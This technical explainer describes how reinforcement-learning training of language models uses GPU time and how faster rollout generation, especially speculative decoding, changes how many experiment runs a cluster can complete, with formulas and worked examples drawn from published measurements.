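# How faster inference and rollout generation change the number of reinforcement-learning experiments a cluster can run

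## How reinforcement learning on language models uses a cluster

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and AI developers use it mainly to improve reasoning, programming and tool use. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of documents, whereas reinforcement learning generates its data during training. The policy (the model in training) writes each attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A complete, scored attempt is called a rollout, and generating rollouts uses the same scarce processors (GPUs) that update the weights.

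A cluster's experiment capacity is the number of runs of a given kind that it can complete in a given period. Suppose a team has exclusive use of 256 GPUs for thirty days. That gives it 184,320 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour. If each run takes 4,000 GPU-hours, the team can complete 46 runs. If faster generation reduced that to 3,000, it could complete 61. Estimating the gain from faster generation requires some knowledge of what the GPUs do during a run.

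### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that much published work uses. A step begins with a batch of prompts. The inference engine, software built to generate text quickly, runs the policy to write a group of answers to each prompt. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 rollouts, and allowed each answer up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. If every answer reached those limits, the policy would write about 11 million tokens before its weights were updated.

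The next step is to score the rollouts. In mathematics, a script can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run tests. Tasks that are harder to check may need a second language model as judge, which also takes GPU time.

The training code then converts scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group. For answer *i* in a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, it is

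$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If only the first of four answers to a problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in each wrong answer a third as strongly. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the four answers the cluster had generated.

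The group average replaces the value model that GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains to estimate the expected score. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without it. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with those of the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16, while Pandey, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NgramRL*, used only 5 on a machine with two A100 GPUs. Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter less. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's or did not divide at all.

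Before the update, the training code runs the finished answers back through the policy to compute the log-probability of every token. The GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Clipping this ratio to a band around 1 limits how far one batch can move the policy. The optimizer then changes the weights, and the system copies them to the inference engine so that the next rollouts come from the updated policy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the system copies 61 GB. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this copy between a training cluster and a separate inference cluster took 9.4 seconds over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, and 29.6 seconds over slower Ethernet.

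Published step counts need careful reading because a step does not always include a new round of generation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is one weight update, and each round of generation produced 8,192 answers, enough for 16 updates on 512 answers each. The 10,400 steps that trained R1-Zero therefore correspond to 650 rounds of generation and about 5.3 million answers. The time per step in that system is not comparable with the time per step in a system that generates new answers before every update.

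### Why generation is slow

Generating answers takes much longer than recomputing their log-probabilities, even though both involve the same tokens. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 32 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Generating the answers took 133.6 seconds per step, and recomputing the log-probabilities took 17.9 seconds.

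An inference engine first processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. Because the prompt's text already exists, the GPU can process all its positions in parallel. The engine then generates the output in a phase called decode, which requires a full pass through the model for every token because each new token depends on the one before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at each pass, the engine keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens, the "keys" and "values" of the attention mechanism, in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache.

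Each decode pass reads every weight from memory but, for a single answer, does little arithmetic with each one. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that decoding one answer with 16-bit weights takes about one arithmetic operation per byte read, while Nvidia's H100 can perform about 295 in the time it takes to read a byte. Such decoding is memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the arithmetic units are nearly idle. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights, and the H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so a pass takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and an answer grows by at most about 210 tokens per second. At that rate, a 12,000-token answer takes nearly a minute.

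Batching helps, because one reading of the weights can serve many answers at once. In the usual account, small batches are memory-bound and large ones compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic becomes the limit. On Singh's figures the crossover for the weights comes at about 295 simultaneous answers. But every answer also has its own KV cache, which each pass must read too, and its size in bytes is

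$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. Sixty-four answers of 4,000 tokens each need about 34 GB of cache, twice the size of the weights. Each pass reads the weights and cache, 50 GB in total, in about 15 milliseconds and produces 64 tokens, so throughput is at most about 4,300 tokens per second. Generating a single answer of the same length yields about 200 tokens per second, so making the batch 64 times larger increases throughput roughly 21 times.

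Decoding is compute-bound mostly in large batches of short answers, while long rollouts stay memory-bound at any batch size because of the time spent reading the cache. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Singh calculates that a batch large enough to make the weight arithmetic the bottleneck spends more time reading cache than weights once its answers pass about 1,400 tokens. Reasoning rollouts are often several times that long.

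Singh's numbers are calculated from hardware specifications, but measurements agree with them. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) profiled four small models on an H100. Processing 256 requests at a time instead of one raised the throughput of one model, OPT-2.7B, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a factor of 33.8. At the largest batches, the attention code spent more than half its cycles waiting for data. The models' older design stores more cache per token, which exaggerates the effect, but the requests averaged only about 500 tokens, which reduces it.

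Memory also limits the batch size. Pandey and colleagues point out that during training, the KV cache has to fit in memory alongside the policy's weights, the gradients and the optimizer state.

### Reasoning runs and agentic runs

In a reasoning run, each rollout is one long answer. The model reads a short prompt, then generates thousands of tokens of reasoning and a result to be checked, so nearly all the generation time goes to decode. In an agentic run, the policy acts in an environment, such as a code repository, a shopping site or a game, and each rollout contains many model calls. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, define a rollout as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. The policy issues a command, the environment executes it, and the result is added to the context for the next call. Gao and colleagues list 30 to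 50 such turns for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, 5 to 30 for the simulated shop WebShop, and fewer than 5 for a mathematics task with tools.

More turns mean more prefill, because the engine has to process new material from the environment at each turn and the history keeps growing. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 GPUs with six H20s, which together cost about the same but have less than half the total arithmetic capacity and more than three times the total memory bandwidth. On FrozenLake, a game of 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished the rollouts in as little as 0.53 of the H20s' time. On the mathematics task, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 of the H800s' time. An optimization that speeds up only decode will therefore do less for a run like FrozenLake than for one long chain of reasoning.

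Agentic runs also spend time on work that faster inference can't shorten. Before a SWE-bench rollout starts, the system must fetch and launch a container with the right repository, and during the rollout it must execute the policy's commands on CPUs. In Gao and colleagues' profile of such a run, generation took only about 54% of the step time even when every environment worked.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

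The step described so far is synchronous, meaning that generation and weight updates take turns. The same GPUs can switch between the two jobs, or two groups of GPUs can each wait while the other works. Every round of rollouts starts from the latest weights, and Gao and colleagues report that production systems often use this arrangement for training quality. It leaves hardware idle, especially when the two groups are in different clusters and the weights have to be sent between them.

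In asynchronous training, generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs. In one such setup, Iso and colleagues used 12 machines for generation and 4 for training. The rollouts come from weights that are a few updates old. This gap is called policy lag, and it can harm learning if it grows too large.

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of overlapping generation with training. In the first, the generators produce a batch with fixed weights, and the trainers then make several updates from it. In the second, a streaming method called PipelineRL, the trainers send new weights to the generators after every update, even in the middle of an answer, and the generators continue from the KV cache computed with the old weights. Both methods levelled off at similar performance, but PipelineRL got there with less compute because its GPUs were idle less.

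In synchronous training, each second saved in generation shortens the step by a second. In asynchronous training, faster generation shortens the step only if the training GPUs were waiting for rollouts. If they weren't, the team has to move GPUs from generation to training, or to another run, to benefit from the speedup.

### What counts as one experiment

The experiments that use the least compute are short ablations, which change or remove one element of a training method to see what difference it makes. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports 80-step runs on two or three H100s that used between 8 and 18 GPU-hours each. Khatri and colleagues used far more compute because they wanted to know how methods behave at scale. Their first round of ablations, with an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200s, took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per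 run. They limited the runs to that size because some of the choices they were testing made training unstable beyond it. In a second round, they removed one component at a time from their finished method and used 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

A full run trains a model about as far as its developers intend. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, out of more than 400,000 for the whole study. Training R1-Zero took about as many GPU-hours on a different chip, using 512 H800s for about 198 hours.

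An experiment is often a sweep, a set of runs over several settings and several random seeds. Several seeds are needed because runs with identical settings can produce different results, so a single run of each method cannot show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. The agent study *How Much, Then Where* (2026) needed 144 training jobs for its main results, at about 48 A100 GPU-hours each, and roughly 9,520 GPU-hours in total, including further checks on the settings. A study by He and colleagues measured how performance changes with the amount of training data, using six data sizes and three seeds per size for each of 18 combinations of model, algorithm and task domain.

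The team with 184,320 GPU-hours could thus complete about 10,000 of the small ablations, 11 of the 16,000-hour runs or a single full run, ignoring that a GB200 does more work per hour than an A100. With three seeds per setting, its 46 runs at 4,000 GPU-hours cover only 15 settings, one of which has to be the unmodified baseline.

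## Measuring the rollout share and converting a speedup into extra runs

Doubling generation speed less than doubles the number of runs a team can complete, because the rest of each step takes as long as before. To estimate the gain, the team has to measure what share of each step's time goes to generation.

### Timing the stages of a step

NeMo RL, the open-source training framework that Iso and colleagues used, divides a synchronous step into five stages:

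$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{data}} + T_{\text{prepare}} + T_{\text{generation}} + T_{\text{log-prob}} + T_{\text{training}}$$

Preparation means copying the new weights to the inference engine and getting it ready to generate. The training stage includes computing the advantages as well as updating the weights. Iso and colleagues timed two kinds of run on mathematics problems, both on the same 32 GPUs. RL-Think is the Qwen3-8B run described earlier, which started from a model that could already reason at length. RL-Zero started from the base version of that model. They ran each with ordinary decoding and again with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the policy to check. The mean times per step, in seconds, were:

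| Stage | RL-Zero, ordinary | RL-Zero, speculative | RL-Think, ordinary | RL-Think, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Preparation | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Generation | 100.0 | 56.6 | 133.6 | 87.0 |
| Log-probabilities | 17.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Training | 31.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| Whole step | 151.2 | 107.5 | 185.3 | 137.4 |

With ordinary decoding, generation took 66% of the RL-Zero step and 72% of the RL-Think step. The list doesn't include scoring, so a team that uses a judge model or a slow test suite would need to time scoring separately.

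Programs send work to a GPU and continue without waiting for the result, so a timer must keep running until the GPU has finished, or until the slowest one has finished when several share a stage. The first steps of a run are also unrepresentative. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run with a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in which the warm-up step took 1,042 seconds, while the median over 30 measured steps was 263 seconds. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) excluded the first four steps of a coding-agent run from their averages because those steps included compilation, memory allocation and starting the sandboxes (isolated environments in which the agent's commands run). This setup time still counts toward the total time of a run, but not toward the generation share of a typical step.

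A short profile can mislead even after the warm-up, because the rollout share changes during training. Generation in RL-Zero slowed sharply over roughly the first 100 steps as the model moved from short answers to long chains of reasoning. *Libra* (2026) describes an agentic run in which the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens and rollout time gradually overtook training time. A team that profiled only the beginning of that run would have underestimated the benefit of faster generation.

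In agentic runs, rollout time includes waiting for commands to finish as well as inference. Each inference engine in Yao and He's run had room for 112 rollouts, but only about 77 were generating at any moment. Most of the others were waiting for a command to finish in a sandbox. Inference time, in turn, includes processing input tokens as well as decode. In the training of an agentic model called Beam, the engines reused stored results for more than 94% of input tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that they still had to process more new input tokens than output tokens through much of the run. If an optimization speeds up only decode, estimates of its effect should therefore count only decode time in the generation share.

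### Measured shares and why they differ

Published rollout shares range from about half of a step to more than 90%. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) timed the first 60 steps of synchronous training on prompts from a production service. Rollouts took 49% of the average step, and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. Their survey also collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for workloads with long outputs, more than 90%.

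Longer contexts raise the share of each training step spent on rollouts. In a post on training research agents that search the web, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the context window of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000, rollouts took more than 90% of the step. Decoding time grew faster than rollout length, which is consistent with the added time needed to read a growing KV cache. Tool time grew only in proportion to rollout length, so tool use did not cause the higher share. The post does not name the hardware, so the exact figure is hard to apply to another cluster.

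A few very long rollouts can also account for much of the time. *Libra* reports that with Qwen3-14B on a set of software tasks, the longest tenth of the rollouts took more than half the total rollout time. How long the slowest rollout takes also depends on the engine's speed. In the runs in *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), the longest answer in a step was nearly always close to the limit of 16,000 tokens. Generating it took 157 seconds when the engine produced 102 tokens per second and 446 seconds when it produced 36. The generation share can therefore change a lot during a run while the longest answers stay the same length.

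The generation share also depends on how efficient the training code is, so a low share is sometimes a sign of slow training code. Yao and He rewrote much of theirs to fit a 125-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, which cut training time per step to about 17 minutes. They estimate that without those optimizations, training would have taken 2.1 to 2.9 hours per step on the same machine. Generation, which took about 22 minutes on three other machines, would then have been a small share of the total time.

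The rollout share also depends on how GPU time is counted. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reconstructs the GPU time for one step from timings on a single A6000. For one of the study's two models, generating a batch of 64 answers took 180 seconds. A step uses 32 such batches, so rollouts take 1.60 of its 2.32 GPU-hours, or 69%. If the same GPU generates in larger batches, rollouts take only 0.76 GPU-hours and their share falls to 51%. Both totals leave out scoring, communication between GPUs and copying the weights.

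When generation and training use separate GPUs, many reports give the hardware split but not the time each stage took. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 20 H100 machines for inference and 8 for training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which puts 71% of the GPUs on generation. The Beam report mentions up to 8,576 inference GPUs and 1,920 training GPUs, or 82% on generation if both peaks came in the same job. Such percentages show how the developers allocated GPUs, and the work may have needed a different split. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists GPU-hours for the four final Olmo 3 models, and the generation share is 50% for two of them, 71% for the third and 88% for the fourth.

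Energy use shows how poorly a GPU allocation can match the workload. The 32-billion-parameter instruction model used 2,853 GPU-hours for generation and the same number for training, but generation consumed 4.7 times as much energy, and the training GPUs were mostly waiting. *PEARL* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for an 8-billion-parameter model learning software repair on SWE-bench. Rollouts took 81.8% of the execution time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

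### The capacity multiplier

Let *g* be the generation share of a synchronous step and *S* the speedup of generation. If the old step took one unit of time, generation took *g* and everything else took 1 − *g*. After the speedup, generation takes *g*/*S* and everything else is unchanged. On a fixed cluster, the number of runs is inversely proportional to the GPU-hours each one uses, so the number of runs grows by the factor

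$$M = \frac{1}{g/S + 1 - g}$$

This is Amdahl's law, a general rule for programs in which only one part gets faster. *M* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *g*), however large *S* becomes.

| Generation share | *S* = 1.25 | *S* = 1.5 | *S* = 2 | *S* = 4 | Generation free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 10.00 |

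An error of twenty percentage points in the rollout share *g* barely changes the expected number of extra runs when the engine is 25% faster, but changes it a lot when the engine is four times as fast.

The RL-Zero timings allow a check. Generation took 100.0 of 151.2 seconds, so *g* is 0.661, and it became 1.77 times as fast. The formula gives

$$M = \frac{1}{0.661/1.77 + 0.339} = 1.40$$

The step time fell from 151.2 to 107.5 seconds, a measured speedup of 1.41 times. This differs slightly from the calculated speedup because the other stages also changed by a fraction of a second. If generation had taken no time, the step would still have taken 51.2 seconds, so the maximum speedup was 2.95 times. In RL-Think, generation took up a larger share of the step, 72%, which raised the maximum speedup to 3.58 times. But the RL-Think step became only 1.35 times as fast, because its generation became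 only 1.54 times as fast.

*Moebius* (2026) describes a way to change how an inference engine spreads a model over GPUs while the engine is running. It reports a measured rollout speedup of 1.16 to 1.25 and uses the same formula to project a speedup of 1.10 to 1.20 for synchronous training as a whole, based on other work in which generation takes 65% to 85% of training time.

### A worked example

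Suppose an experiment consists of 1,000 steps like those of RL-Zero. With ordinary decoding, it takes 42 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,344 GPU-hours. With faster generation, it takes just under 30 hours, or 956 GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,024 such GPUs provides 737,280 GPU-hours in thirty days, enough for 548 runs with ordinary decoding or 771 with faster generation.

Those totals include fractions of runs. If the team splits the cluster into 32 groups of 32 GPUs and each group does one run after another, the change raises the number of runs each group finishes in a month from 17 to 24, and the cluster's total from 544 to 768. The example also assumes that every GPU is busy all month, no run fails, and a run consists only of steps. Two hours of start-up and final evaluation per run would lower the multiplier from 1.41 to 1.38, because faster generation during training doesn't shorten that time. The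 example also leaves out the work of building and testing the faster system.

Other experiments use far more GPU time for the same number of steps. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer through its screen, reports about 23,040 GPU-hours for a 1,000-step run with a 35-billion-parameter model, 17 times as much as the RL-Zero example. The thirty-day budget would cover 32 runs of that size, and a multiplier of 1.41 would add 13 more, compared with 223 in the RL-Zero example.

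### Asynchronous runs

An asynchronous step lasts about as long as generation or training, whichever is slower. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, the average step took 353 seconds and generating its rollouts took 336, while the previous batch's update ran in parallel. A similar step without rollouts took 110 seconds. Generation could therefore become about three times as fast before training became the slower of the two, and until then nearly all of the speedup would carry over to the step. *Moebius* makes the same point about training in which rollouts lag by one update and generation is the bottleneck.

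In other runs, most generation already overlaps with training, so the relevant quantity is exposed generation, the time the training GPUs sit idle waiting for rollouts. If they wait for a fraction *w* of each step, faster generation can remove at most that wait, so with the hardware unchanged the multiplier on the number of runs cannot exceed 1/(1 − *w*).

Several teams have published this fraction. *Olmo 3* reports that its training GPUs waited 75% of the time. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) ran coding agents with large open models and found waits of 30% to 74%. Yao and He's training machine waited for 331 seconds of an average 1,344-second step, or about 25%.

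| Run | Generation GPUs | Training GPUs | Training GPUs waiting | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32B, outputs up to 32k tokens | 160 | 64 (H100) | 75% | 4.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5, 64k | 128 | 128 (H200) | 74% | 3.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, 32k | 64 | 32 (H200) | 60% | 2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, 32k | 192 | 64 (H200) | 30% | 1.4 |
| Yao and He, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 131k | 24 | 8 (B200) | 25% | 1.3 |

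The last column is a rough guide. Chen and colleagues' 256-GPU Qwen run supports it well, since its training GPUs could process 2.75 rollouts per second and received 1.95, a ratio of 1.41. For *Olmo 3*, the sources disagree about the speedup at which training would become the bottleneck. The waiting time implies fourfold, but the developers put it beyond eightfold.

If rollouts in Yao and He's run became 1.5 times as fast, generating a batch would take 896 seconds, but training on it would still take 1,013. Each step would therefore be only 1.33 times as fast, and the inference machines would start waiting instead of the training machines.

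Iso and colleagues ran RL-Think with a policy lag of one update in the asynchronous setup mentioned earlier, with 12 machines for generation and 4 for training. Speculative decoding cut exposed generation, the time training spends waiting for rollouts, from 10.4 seconds to 0.6. The whole step fell from 75.0 seconds to 60.5, a 1.24x speedup, compared with 1.35x in the synchronous run. The drop in exposed generation accounts for only 9.8 of the 14.5 seconds saved. Removing all exposed generation would have given a speedup of about 1.16x, so waiting time alone would have underpredicted the gain, and some other part of the step must also have become faster.

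A team can also keep training at the same pace and use fewer GPUs for generation. With the same split of 12 generation and 4 training machines, if generation becomes 1.5 times as fast, eight machines can produce what 12 did, and the run needs 12 machines in total instead of 16. A cluster can then hold 16/12 = 1.33 times as many such runs, each taking as long as before. The capacity formula gives the same answer if *g* stands for the generation share of the GPUs: 1/(0.75/1.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. On 256 machines, 21 runs could proceed at once instead of 16.

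This is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that generation throughput is proportional to the number of machines, that the remaining machines have enough memory for the KV cache, and that policy lag doesn't increase. Each remaining machine also has to handle 50% more rollouts, so the speedup must hold at larger batch sizes. Finally, the freed machines have to be usable for another run. A team with a single 16-machine cluster would free four machines, too few for a second run of the same kind.

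Sometimes a team gains more from reallocating GPUs than from faster software. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a terminal, an early configuration split the GPUs badly, with only one copy of the model generating rollouts. Reassigning GPUs to run three copies reduced generation time from 58.9 minutes to 19.6 and the whole step from about 60 minutes to 23, a 2.6-fold speedup on the same hardware. An inference speedup measured before this change would have looked far more valuable than the same speedup measured after it.

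### When only part of the cluster does reinforcement learning

Most clusters that train language models also do other work, such as pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction *r* of the compute and its runs become *M* times as cheap, a team that keeps the same mix of work can do more of everything by the factor

$$M_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{1 - r + r/M}$$

Morrison and colleagues give an unusually complete account of such a mix. Developing the Olmo 3 models took 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data generation on another machine. Reinforcement learning used 1.41 million of them, or 17%. Applying the RL-Zero multiplier of 1.41 to that share would let the whole programme grow by about 5%. Generating rollouts took 910,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the total, so even eliminating that time entirely would allow only about 12% more work overall.

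A team that holds its other work constant and puts all the savings back into reinforcement learning gets 1.41 times as many reinforcement-learning runs, whatever *r* is. Anyone giving an estimate should state which of the two gains they mean, because 5% and 41% can describe the same improvement on the same cluster. In the Olmo 3 project, development used 91% to 93% of the reinforcement-learning compute and the final runs used the rest, so most of the benefit would have gone to experiments.

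### Learning speed

The capacity formula counts runs and assumes that each one is worth as much as before. To separate the two, Iso and colleagues use a decomposition that they credit to the developers of PipelineRL:

$$\text{learning speed} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{throughput}$$

Throughput is the amount of rollout and training work the system completes per unit of time, and effectiveness is how much useful learning signal it extracts from that work. Some ways of speeding up generation, such as using older weights or less precise arithmetic, change the rollouts, and the policy may then need more steps to reach the same performance. If it needs *k* times as many steps, the gain in capacity falls from *M* to *M*/*k*. With an *M* of 1.41, needing 10% more steps reduces the gain to 1.28, and needing 41% more cancels it.

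Exact speculative decoding doesn't change the distribution of rollouts, so *k* should be 1. Iso and colleagues' accuracy curves are consistent with that. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, RL-Zero's accuracy rose from about 3% to 33% with or without speculative decoding. The 1.41 multiplier can therefore also be read as a gain in learning speed, at least for that run.

A system can also have high throughput and waste much of it. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p* and writes *G* answers to it, the chance that they all receive the same score, and so teach it nothing, is

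$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Gholipour and colleagues calculate that, with groups of eight rollouts, about 43% of groups carry no signal at a success rate of 90%, and about two-thirds carry none at 95%. In Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, the policy solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, which helps explain why the training GPUs waited so long even though generation had just as many GPUs. Yao and He generated an average of 1,393 rollouts per step to obtain 1,026 they could train on. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty would have increased the supply of usable rollouts in both runs without a faster engine.

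Gholipour and colleagues propose measuring the GPU-hours a method needs to reach a stated level of performance, and plotting the result for several levels, because a method can be ahead early in training and behind later. Few papers provide the data needed to do this. Of the 80 methods in their comparison, papers report only a faster system for 50, only a reduction in the rollout work the policy needed for 17, and both for 12. For most published speedups, an estimate of extra runs therefore relies on the untested assumption that the policy needs the same amount of rollout work as before.

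### Common errors

The most frequent mistake is to quote the speedup of generation as if it applied to the whole step. According to Gholipour and colleagues, the developers of a system called DORA report a gain of up to 8.2 on rollouts and 2.12 end to end. Both numbers are correct, but only the second bears on how many runs a cluster can complete. When a paper gives both for the same configuration, rearranging the capacity formula recovers the generation share:

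$$g = \frac{1 - 1/M}{1 - 1/S}$$

Iso and colleagues simulated a 235-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs and projected that speeding up rollouts 2.72 times would speed up the whole training step 1.70 times, and that speeding them up 6.49 times would speed up the step 2.22 times. Both projections imply that rollouts take 65% of the original step time, so they are consistent. A calculated share above 100% would mean that the rollout and step speedups had different baselines. Gholipour and colleagues found this in ROSE, whose developers report speedups of 1.2 to 1.5 times on rollouts and 1.3 to 3.3 times end to end, using different hardware allocations for the two comparisons.

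Multiplying step speedups that were each measured on the original system also inflates estimates. Suppose a team has already applied speculative decoding to RL-Zero, shortening the step by a factor of 1.41, and then makes generation twice as fast again. The combined gain is about 1.9, because after speculative decoding generation takes only 56.6 seconds, or 53% of the step. The second improvement alone would have shortened the original step by a factor of 1.49, so multiplying the two factors would give 2.10.

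Even that figure assumes that the two improvements don't overlap, but they often do. Better scheduling, stopping long answers early and speculative decoding all reduce the time that GPUs spend waiting for the last few rollouts, so whichever the team adds first leaves less waiting for the others to remove. The combined gain can only be reliably determined by measuring four configurations: the baseline, each method alone and both together. Gholipour and colleagues sort methods into seven families, which makes 21 possible pairs, and found a measured incremental gain for only two of them.

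The number of experiments a cluster can run depends on the GPU-hours each run uses, while a run's duration determines how long a researcher waits for the result. RL-Think took 185.3 seconds per step in the synchronous system and 75.0 in the asynchronous one, which was almost 2.5 times as fast but had twice as many machines. Assuming the same batch size and the same four GPUs per machine, 1,000 steps used 1,647 GPU-hours in the synchronous system and 1,333 in the asynchronous one, so the cluster could complete only 1.24 times as many runs. The two *CUA-Gym* runs each took about five days, but the one with the larger model ran on 512 GPUs instead of 192 and used 61,440 GPU-hours instead of 23,040.

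## Speeding up rollouts with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding shortened the RL-Zero step from 151.2 to 107.5 seconds by using arithmetic capacity that ordinary decoding leaves idle. A small, fast drafter model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass. On a memory-bound GPU, checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one, because the GPU reads the weights once either way. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports a speedup of two to three times for an 11-billion-parameter model. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reports 2 to 2.5 times for a 70-billion-parameter model.

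### One cycle of drafting and checking

Let *k* be the number of tokens the drafter proposes, *q*(*x*) the probability it gave to token *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability the policy gives to the same token in the same position. One cycle works as follows:

1. The drafter writes *k* tokens, sampling each one from *q*.
2. The policy processes all *k* tokens in parallel, which yields *p* for each of their positions and for the position after the last one.
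3. Starting with the first token, the engine accepts each with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards that token and all later ones. It draws a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. If the engine accepts all *k* tokens, it draws one more from *p* at the next position.

A cycle therefore produces at least one token and at most *k* + 1.

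The output follows the policy's distribution exactly, whatever the drafter proposes. A token *x* can appear in two ways. The drafter can propose it and the engine accept it, which happens with probability *q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), or min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). Alternatively, the engine can reject another proposal and draw *x* as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is one minus the sum of all the minimums, which equals the sum of all the positive parts of *p* − *q*. That sum is also the number by which step 4 divides, so the two cancel, and the probability of *x* is

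$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0,\; p(x) - q(x)) = p(x)$$

Suppose the policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the drafter gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The engine always accepts a drafted B or C, and accepts a drafted A with probability 5/7. It therefore rejects A in 20% of all cases, and then chooses B or C with equal probability. B appears with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and C with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, matching the policy. If the engine drew the replacement from *p* itself, A would appear 60% of the time instead of 50%.

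A bad drafter therefore wastes time but doesn't bias the rollouts. The proof also holds with settings such as temperature, as long as *p* and *q* are the probabilities after those settings are applied. In practice, the rollout distribution matches the policy's only up to hardware rounding error. As Iso and colleagues point out, the training code must also compute its log-probabilities and loss with the policy, not the drafter, because otherwise the run would optimize a different objective.

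### Expected tokens per pass

If the engine accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a cycle yields one token for certain, a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number, the acceptance length, is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, each pass of the policy produces 2.95 tokens on average. Raising *k* to 7 gives 4.16, and no draft length can give more than 5 at that *a*. The formula assumes that tokens are accepted independently, which isn't quite true, but it fits measurements fairly well. Three-token drafts in RL-Zero had an acceptance length of 3.32, which implies an *a* of 0.877. With that value, the formula predicts 4.43 for five-token drafts and 5.29 for seven-token drafts. Iso and colleagues measured 4.35 and 5.06.

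The speedup is smaller than the acceptance length because drafting and checking both take time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, write it as

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{L \times T_{\text{policy}}}{k \times T_{\text{drafter}} + T_{\text{check}}}$$

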